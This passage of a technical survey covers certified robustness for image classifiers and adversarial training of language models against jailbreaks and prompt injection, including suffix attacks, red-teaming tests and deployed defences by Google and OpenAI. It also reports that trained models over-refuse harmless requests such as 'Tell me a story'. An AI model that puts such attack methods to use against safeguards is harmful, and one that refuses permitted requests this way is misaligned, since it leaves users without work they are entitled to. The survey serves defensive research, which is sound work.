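Randomised smoothing can certify a network of any size because it needs only the network's answers, not an analysis of its weights. It turns a classifier $f$ into a smoothed classifier $g$, which returns the label that $f$ gives most often when random noise is added to the image. Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, build on this definition, which for plain smoothing reads

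$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose that $f$ gives the top label with probability at least $p$ under this noise, and that an attacker moves the image by a Euclidean distance $r$. This shifts the centre of the noise by $r$. The top label's probability falls most if $f$ gives that label on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Even then it is at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. The label keeps its majority as long as this exceeds one half, which holds for every $r$ below the certified radius

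$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Jung and Szyller used a noise level of $\sigma = 0.25$. At that level, if $p = 0.9$, the radius is $0.25 \times 1.28 = 0.32$, so no alteration shorter than 0.32 can change the smoothed classifier's answer.

In practice, one estimates $p$ by running the network on many noisy copies of the image, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Sampling also limits the radius. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 0.95 at $\sigma = 0.25$.

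Dhar and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for plain smoothing fit this limit. At $\sigma = 0.25$, certified accuracy is 60.2% at a radius of 0.25, 43.4% at 0.5 and zero at 1.0. Doubling the noise raises certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 to 23.2%, but lowers accuracy at radius zero from 75.3% to 65.2%.

These certificates are weaker against ∞-norm attacks. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 0.43, so the certified accuracy of 43.4% at radius 0.5 also holds for that budget. A change of 8/255 moves it 1.74, and at $\sigma = 0.5$ certified accuracy is only 9.3% even at the smaller radius of 1.5.

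Smoothing certifies each image separately, whereas the smoothed certificate of Yang and colleagues bounds an average loss. The per-image certificates do not cover the original network without noise, so they cannot verify an existing adversarially trained model. Adversarial training can still help smoothing. According to Dhar and colleagues, Salman and others (2019) enlarged the certificates by adversarially training the underlying classifier.

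### Certified and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10

The table compares certified and heuristic methods under ∞-norm attacks from AutoAttack. A dash means the source gives no figure. For projected gradient training, certified accuracy covers only the first 500 test images.

| Budget | Training | Unaltered | Under attack | Certified | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | Melis and colleagues |
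| 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% | *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* |
| 2/255 | Projected gradient | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% | *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | Melis and colleagues |
| 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | — | 40.39% | Melis and colleagues |
| 8/255 | Projected gradient | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% | *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* |
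| 8/255 | Large vision transformer, adversarial training | 95.76% | 74.97% | — | Wu and colleagues |

SortNet, an older design whose layers cannot increase the distance between two inputs, still has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255. Melis and colleagues quote that figure from SortNet's original paper. The AD-CERT, CC-Dist and projected gradient rows all use the same seven-layer convolutional architecture.

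At 8/255, the transformer's accuracy under attack is almost 35 points above the best certified accuracy, but most of this difference has little to do with certification, because the transformer is much larger and was trained on many generated images. Among the seven-layer networks, projected gradient training gives accuracy only 5 points higher than AD-CERT under attack, but 24 points higher on unaltered images. Certifiability therefore reduces ordinary accuracy more than it reduces robustness.

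The seven-layer networks are not the best heuristic models at 2/255 either. The 8/255 budget includes every alteration of up to 2/255, so the transformer's worst-case accuracy is at least as high at 2/255 as at 8/255. Its accuracy under attack at 2/255 is likely well above 75%.

### Loose proofs and missed failures

Exact verification shows how much of the gap between error under attack and certified error comes from failures the attack missed and how much comes from a loose proof. The table uses the MNIST results of Tjeng and colleagues for networks that also had an earlier, looser bound. The last column gives the share of the original gap that came from missed failures.

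| Training and budget | Error under attack | True error | Earlier bound | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient, 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 15.41% | 11% |
| Upper bound, 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% | 16% |
| Upper bound, 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% | 14% |
| Upper bound, 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% | 25% |
| Upper bound, 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% | 42% |

In all five cases, the looseness of the proofs accounts for more than half of the gap, and for nearly 90% of it on the adversarially trained network. But failures that the attack missed matter more at larger budgets. At a budget of 0.4, the attack failed on about one in five of the images for which a permitted alteration could have fooled the network.

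Tjeng and colleagues found that the attack usually succeeded when a small alteration was enough, and often failed when the smallest successful alteration was close to the budget. They point out that a network could look robust without being so if most of its failures lay just inside the budget. Training against a fixed budget might push failures toward that edge, though they did not test this.

Another of their MNIST networks suggests that a wide gap can come mostly from unfinished computation. Its true error was between 14.4% and 30.8%. After they set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second layer's to zero, the range narrowed to between 15.0% and 18.3%, while the error on unaltered images rose by only 0.04 points. Because this changed the network, it does not prove that the original's error was near the bottom of its range.

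For adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the gap between measured and certified accuracy is much wider, and nobody has separated its two parts. At 2/255, accuracy under attack is 73.26% and certified accuracy is 1.2%, with up to ten minutes of verification per image. Melis and colleagues report certified accuracy of about zero for their own adversarially trained teachers because the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Those images may still be robust.

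More computing time alone may not help much. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, the total time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours, and the best trade-offs stayed the same. Those networks were trained to be easy to verify, so images still unresolved after 100 seconds are unlikely to be easier to resolve on an ordinary adversarially trained network.

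Results on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, fall in between. For a projected gradient network at a budget of 1/255, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports 34.2% accuracy under attack and 17.4% certified accuracy on the first 500 images. Those images seem easier than average, because the CC-Dist network has a certified accuracy of 32.6% on them but about 28% on the full set. Even so, the verifier confirmed roughly half of the measured robustness of a network not trained on bounds.

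Sometimes the bounds are tight enough to rank a certified network against a heuristic one. On MNIST at 0.3, AD-CERT has a certified accuracy of 93.98%, while its adversarially trained teacher scores 93.83% under AutoAttack. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy is an upper bound, so the certified network is more robust on this test set, although the two bounds differ by only about 15 images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the bounds do not settle the ranking, because the AD-CERT network's true robust accuracy lies between 35.84% and 36.69%, while its teacher's could be anything up to 41.99%. Ranking them would take either an attack that pushes the teacher's accuracy below 35.84% or a verifier that certifies the teacher on more than 36.69% of the test images.

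## Language models: adversarial training where no guarantee applies

A verifier can check a small image classifier because the permitted alterations form a simple region around each image, whereas prompts to a language model have no such region. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but people can often reword a request until the model complies. Adversarial training adds reworded prompts, or numerical substitutes for them, to the training data. None of the methods described below certifies the trained model.

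### Why the proof does not carry over

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The smoothness condition of Sinha and colleagues requires inputs that can change gradually, but one token cannot change gradually into another. The duality formula still holds, because its general form covers any measurable loss and cost, but the worst case is hard to compute. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt, and no known gradient method provably finds the worst one.

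A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that can change gradually. The proof could apply to embeddings if the loss were smooth enough, but the resulting certificate would have little to do with text. *MixAT* (2025) points out that an altered embedding generally matches no token. The region around an embedding may also contain no other token's embedding. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) lets each embedding move by 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length. If two embeddings of average length are at right angles, the distance between them is 14 to 28 times that limit. Even a perfect certificate at this limit would then not cover replacing a single word. It would also not cover adding words, which changes the number of embeddings.

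Distance between texts is also a poor guide to harm. Adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a text, while two requests for the same thing may have no words in common. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) therefore defines safety by the model's answer, which should not contain harmful content whatever the prompt. This requirement includes no transport cost, so there is no budget $\rho$ for a certificate to use.

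*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that a language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A model that always opens with a refusal looks safe in ordinary tests, so training may never teach it to correct an answer that has started badly.

### Training on altered embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues' main method is continuous adversarial training, or CAT. Each training example has a harmful prompt $x$, a safe answer $y$ (always a short refusal) and a harmful answer $\hat y$. Write $f_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The adversary alters the prompt's embeddings to make the harmful answer as likely as possible:

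$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\; \log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta),$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th token's embedding. The model then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta^*) - \log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta^*)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)\big],$$

where $x_u$ and $y_u$ are ordinary requests and good answers to them. The table compares this with the penalised objective, in which the model minimises the average of $\sup_z\{\ell(\theta; z) - \gamma c(z, z_0)\}$.

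| | Penalised adversarial training | CAT |
|---|---|---|
| What the adversary alters | The input | The embedding of each token in the prompt |
| Limit on the alteration | A penalty of $\gamma$ per unit of cost | A fixed distance $\epsilon$ for each token |
| What the adversary maximises | The training loss minus the penalty | The probability of one harmful answer |
| What the model minimises | The loss on the altered input | The harmful answer's log-probability minus the safe answer's, plus the loss on ordinary requests |
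| When the search provably succeeds | $\gamma > L$ | No known condition |

In the penalised method, the adversary raises the same loss that the model lowers. In CAT, the adversary only makes the harmful answer more likely and ignores the safe answer, although the training loss depends on both. Suppose alteration A gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.3 and the safe answer 0.1, while alteration B gives them 0.2 and 0.001. The adversary chooses A, where the training loss is $\ln(0.3/0.1) \approx 1.1$, although the loss at B is higher, at $\ln(0.2/0.001) \approx 5.3$. Even a perfect search would therefore miss the worst case, and Danskin's theorem would not justify the update. Xhonneux and colleagues leave for future work an adversary that also makes the safe answer less likely.

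The penalised method has no equivalent of the last term of the objective. Its surrogate is never below the ordinary loss, so a model cannot do well on altered inputs while doing badly on unaltered ones. In CAT, a model can minimise the first expectation by refusing every request, and only the last term, which is computed on ordinary requests, penalises this. A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary requests because it keeps the model close to its original behaviour instead.

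### Training on text and on hidden activations

CAT's main advantage is that it needs little computation. An earlier method, R2D2, trains on altered text and needs about 2,570 passes through the network to find one altered prompt, while CAT needs 20. Xhonneux and colleagues timed one training update of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters at 1,568 seconds for R2D2 and 3.2 seconds for CAT. They estimate that R2D2's whole training run takes at least 299 times as much computation as CAT's.

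They also tested whether robustness to altered embeddings carries over to altered text. Across versions of one small Gemma model, losses under the two kinds of attack had a correlation of 0.99, but the reported p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a comparison of only four models. Better evidence comes from a control experiment, in which training Gemma with CAPO but without the alterations did not improve robustness.

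*MixAT* combines altered text with altered embeddings. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) aims to make training even more efficient by updating fewer parameters.

Latent adversarial training alters the model's hidden activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another. Casper and others (2024) used an untargeted version, in which the adversary only tries to make the desired answer less likely. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave the adversary a specific harmful answer to aim for. Their adversary changes the activations at four layers, with a separate limit on the Euclidean size of the change at each. They expected this to work better than changing the embeddings because hidden layers represent text more abstractly.

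On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the average success rate over six attacks was 19.6% before training. Training on refusals without an adversary reduced it to 6.0%, and adding altered embeddings and activations reduced it to 1.8%, so more than three quarters of the total improvement came from refusal training alone. The experiment does not separate the effect of altered activations from that of altered embeddings on this model. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests.

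These success rates may be too high, because an automated grader decided which answers were harmful. Sheshadri and colleagues checked some answers by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the successes the grader counted were errors. But they also manually found prompts that made the trained model comply.

### The cost in usefulness

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, applied continuous adversarial training (CAT) to six models. The table gives the success rate of an automated attack that adds a suffix to the prompt, and a win rate that measures usefulness. The win rate is the share of ordinary requests on which a judging model rated the tested model's answer above an older reference model's, adjusted for answer length.

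| Model | Attack success before | After | Win rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 76.9% | 36.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 91.0% | 15.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 91.1% | 77.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% |

Attack success fell on every model, but so did usefulness. Mistral went from clearly better than the reference model to much worse. Llama 3.1's win rate fell 40 points, even though its attack success rate was already low and had little room to improve.

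Fu and Wang propose a variant that adds a term to keep the embedding matrix from stretching some directions much more than others. It raised the win rate of Vicuna to 65.1% and of Mistral to 29.1%, but attacks also succeeded slightly more often. Fu and Wang also gave the adversarial part of the loss one fifth of the weight it has in CAT, which could by itself explain the gain in usefulness. Changing the strength of the new term had little consistent effect, which makes that explanation more plausible.

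Standard knowledge tests can miss this problem. Xhonneux and colleagues explain that these tests usually leave out the chat format used in deployment, so a model can refuse most requests in conversation and still score well. They found that an R2D2 model refused harmless requests such as "Tell me a story" because they had the same grammatical form as the harmful training prompts.

### Broader tests

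Most adversarially trained models still complied with a majority of harmful requests when testers combined several attacks tailored to each model. Hu and colleagues measured this on 100 requests, counting a request as a failure if any of five tests succeeded. XSTest measures how often a model answers harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Training | Suffix test | Any of five tests | XSTest |
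|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 39% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 4% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent | 9% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | MixAT | 4% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | DAT | 8% | 36% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Original | 92% | 100% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | CAT | 9% | 93% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MixAT | 5% | 75% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | DAT | 5% | 18% | 46.4% |

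All the trained models would have seemed quite robust on the suffix test alone. The conclusion depends on the choice of test, as it did for the image defences that resisted only one type of gradient search.

Hu and colleagues' method, DAT, uses a second language model to write a wider range of harmful prompts and then alters their embeddings as CAT does. All the trained Llama models lost about 20 points on XSTest, although the DAT model's MMLU score stayed at 64%.

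DAT's large advantage comes from one of the five tests, whose prompts came from the same kind of generator that wrote DAT's training prompts. On the other four tests, the average success rate on Llama 3 was between 4% and 5% for both CAT and DAT. The training and test requests came from different collections, so DAT had not simply memorised the test. But the result does not show that DAT would have the same advantage on a test unrelated to its training.

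Both parts of DAT seem to matter. Without the altered embeddings, 88% of requests still failed at least one test. Hu and colleagues separately compared training on the 16 most damaging generated prompts for each request with training on the 16 least damaging. At equal helpfulness, robustness on the generator-based test was 78% with the most damaging prompts and 39% with the least damaging.

Hu and colleagues also removed the distance limit $\epsilon$ and restricted the adversary only by the number of search steps. In the penalised objective, this corresponds to $\gamma = 0$, which is as far below the threshold as $\gamma$ can go. The worst case is then the maximum over all embeddings, and training uses whichever embedding the search has reached when it stops.

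Hu and colleagues prove a bound on the error from using generated prompts. If the robust loss lies between $-M$ and $M$, and the generator's prompts differ from real ones by an average total variation distance of at most $\varepsilon$, the average robust loss on generated prompts is within $2M\varepsilon$ of the average on real ones. These two averages can never differ by more than $2M$, so the bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is well below 1. They do not measure $\varepsilon$ for their generator. The theorem also concerns the true worst-case loss for each prompt, which the embedding search may not find.

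### Reweighting the training prompts

One kind of distributional robustness does carry over to language models exactly. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, let an adversary change how much each training prompt counts, within a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weights. If prompt $i$ has loss $\ell_i$ after the embedding search, its worst-case weight is proportional to

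$$e^{\ell_i/(\lambda+\kappa)},$$

where $\kappa$ is a fixed penalty and $\lambda$ depends on the limit. With three prompts whose losses are 0, 0 and 2, a value of $\lambda+\kappa = 1$ gives the third prompt 79% of the weight. A value of 10 gives it 38%, close to an equal share.

Finding these weights does not require a smooth loss. But the adversary cannot create new prompts, and the weights are wrong if the embedding search underestimates a loss. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee robustness to substantially different attacks.

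They added the reweighting to existing methods and tested the models on 40 harmful and 40 harmless requests. The table gives attack success averaged over four tests.

| Model | Training | Attack success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Original | 85.0% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | CAPO | 44.1% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B | CAPO with reweighting | 20.6% | 95% |
| Zephyr 7B | Original | 85.6% | 100% |
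| Zephyr 7B | CAPO | 22.6% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | CAPO with reweighting | 12.1% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 5.0% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 6.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT with reweighting | 0.0% | 65% |

On Mistral, reweighting halved attack success with almost no drawbacks. On the other two models, it also lowered attack success but made them refuse many more harmless requests. A different way of setting $\lambda$ on Llama 3 avoided the extra refusals but reduced attack success only to 4.5%.

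Small differences in these results mean little. A released Llama 3 model trained with CAT had an attack success rate of 1.3%, while Zhang and colleagues measured 6.3% after retraining the model with the same public code. This 5-point difference is as large as many of the gains from reweighting.

### Theory for simplified models

*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) studies how long the suffixes used in training need to be. Its theorem concerns a much simpler task than answering requests. The model must predict the value that an unknown linear rule assigns to a new vector of $d$ numbers, given a prompt with $N$ example vectors and their values. An adversary appends $M$ more examples and may move each added vector by a limited distance.

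The model is a single layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the layers in a real language model. Fu and colleagues assume normally distributed data, a particular starting point for the weights and unlimited training time. They also train on an upper bound of the robust loss, because the true maximum is too hard to analyse. If the suffixes are not much longer than the original prompt and the permitted distance grows as $\sqrt d$, the robust error is at most of the order of

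$$d + \frac{d^2}{N} + N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}.$$

The last term stays the same if the test suffix quadruples in length and the training suffix doubles. In this sense, training on short suffixes protects against much longer ones.

The term can still be large. Ignoring constants, with $N = 100$ and $M_{\text{test}} = 100$, it is 10,000 when $M_{\text{train}} = 10$ and 1 when $M_{\text{train}} = 100$. To keep it small as prompts get longer, the training suffixes must be about as long as the test suffixes. The square-root rule therefore describes how this bound scales but does not guarantee that a short training suffix is enough.

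Fu and colleagues also trained five real models on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and tested them on suffixes of up to 120. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced attack success by at least 30% in every setting. It took 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes. The success of the attack used in training rose with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. This is consistent with the theorem, but other formulas that increase with test length and decrease with training length might fit equally well.

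Training with longer suffixes did not help against a different kind of attack. On Vicuna, training with 20-token suffixes reduced that attack's success rate from 84% to 42%, but training with 50-token suffixes reduced it only to 55%.

Fu and Wang used a similar linear model to explain why altering embeddings helps against changes to the original input. Their bound on the robust error falls as the training limit $\epsilon$ grows. But their formula for the trained model implies that, for a fixed embedding matrix, a larger $\epsilon$ shrinks every prediction toward zero. Attacks can't change the output of a model that always predicts zero, but such a model is useless, like the constant classifiers that large budgets produce on images. The bound therefore does not distinguish learning to resist attacks from learning to ignore the prompt.

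### Model size and training effort

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how robustness changes with scale. They mostly turned language models into classifiers, such as spam detectors, so they could define a successful attack without a judge. Their adversarially trained models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters.

Size alone did not reliably make models harder to attack. On the spam task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also reports no consistent benefit from size alone in a comparison of three Qwen2.5 models.

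Adversarial training helped at every model size. Each round added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computation in total. Their robustness also transferred better to a slightly different attack, but it did not transfer reliably to a very different one at any model size.

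Attackers can use more computation too. Howe and colleagues plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computation spent on adversarial training, on logarithmic scales. The slope was below 1 for every model size. If the slope were 0.5, doubling the adversarial training computation would increase the computation an attacker needs by only 41%. The curves moved in the defender's favour as models grew, so defence might eventually need less computation than attack if the trend continued.

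### Deployed systems

The experiments above mostly use open models with at most 14 billion parameters. Developers also use adversarial training in products they release, particularly against prompt injection, in which a website or document contains text meant to give the model instructions its user did not intend.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, covers adversarial fine-tuning of Gemini, tests of Gemini 2.5 against attacks that adapt to the defence, and the use of adversarial training alongside other defences.

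OpenAI released a newly adversarially trained model for the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas after its automated testing found a new class of prompt injections. The testing system is a model trained by reinforcement learning to find such attacks. According to ITPro, OpenAI continuously trains updated agents against its best automated attacker and prioritizes the attacks that currently succeed. Like the objective of Mądry and colleagues, this method combines a search for attacks with training against them, but here a trained model does the search. The method's effectiveness therefore depends on which attacks that model can find. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".
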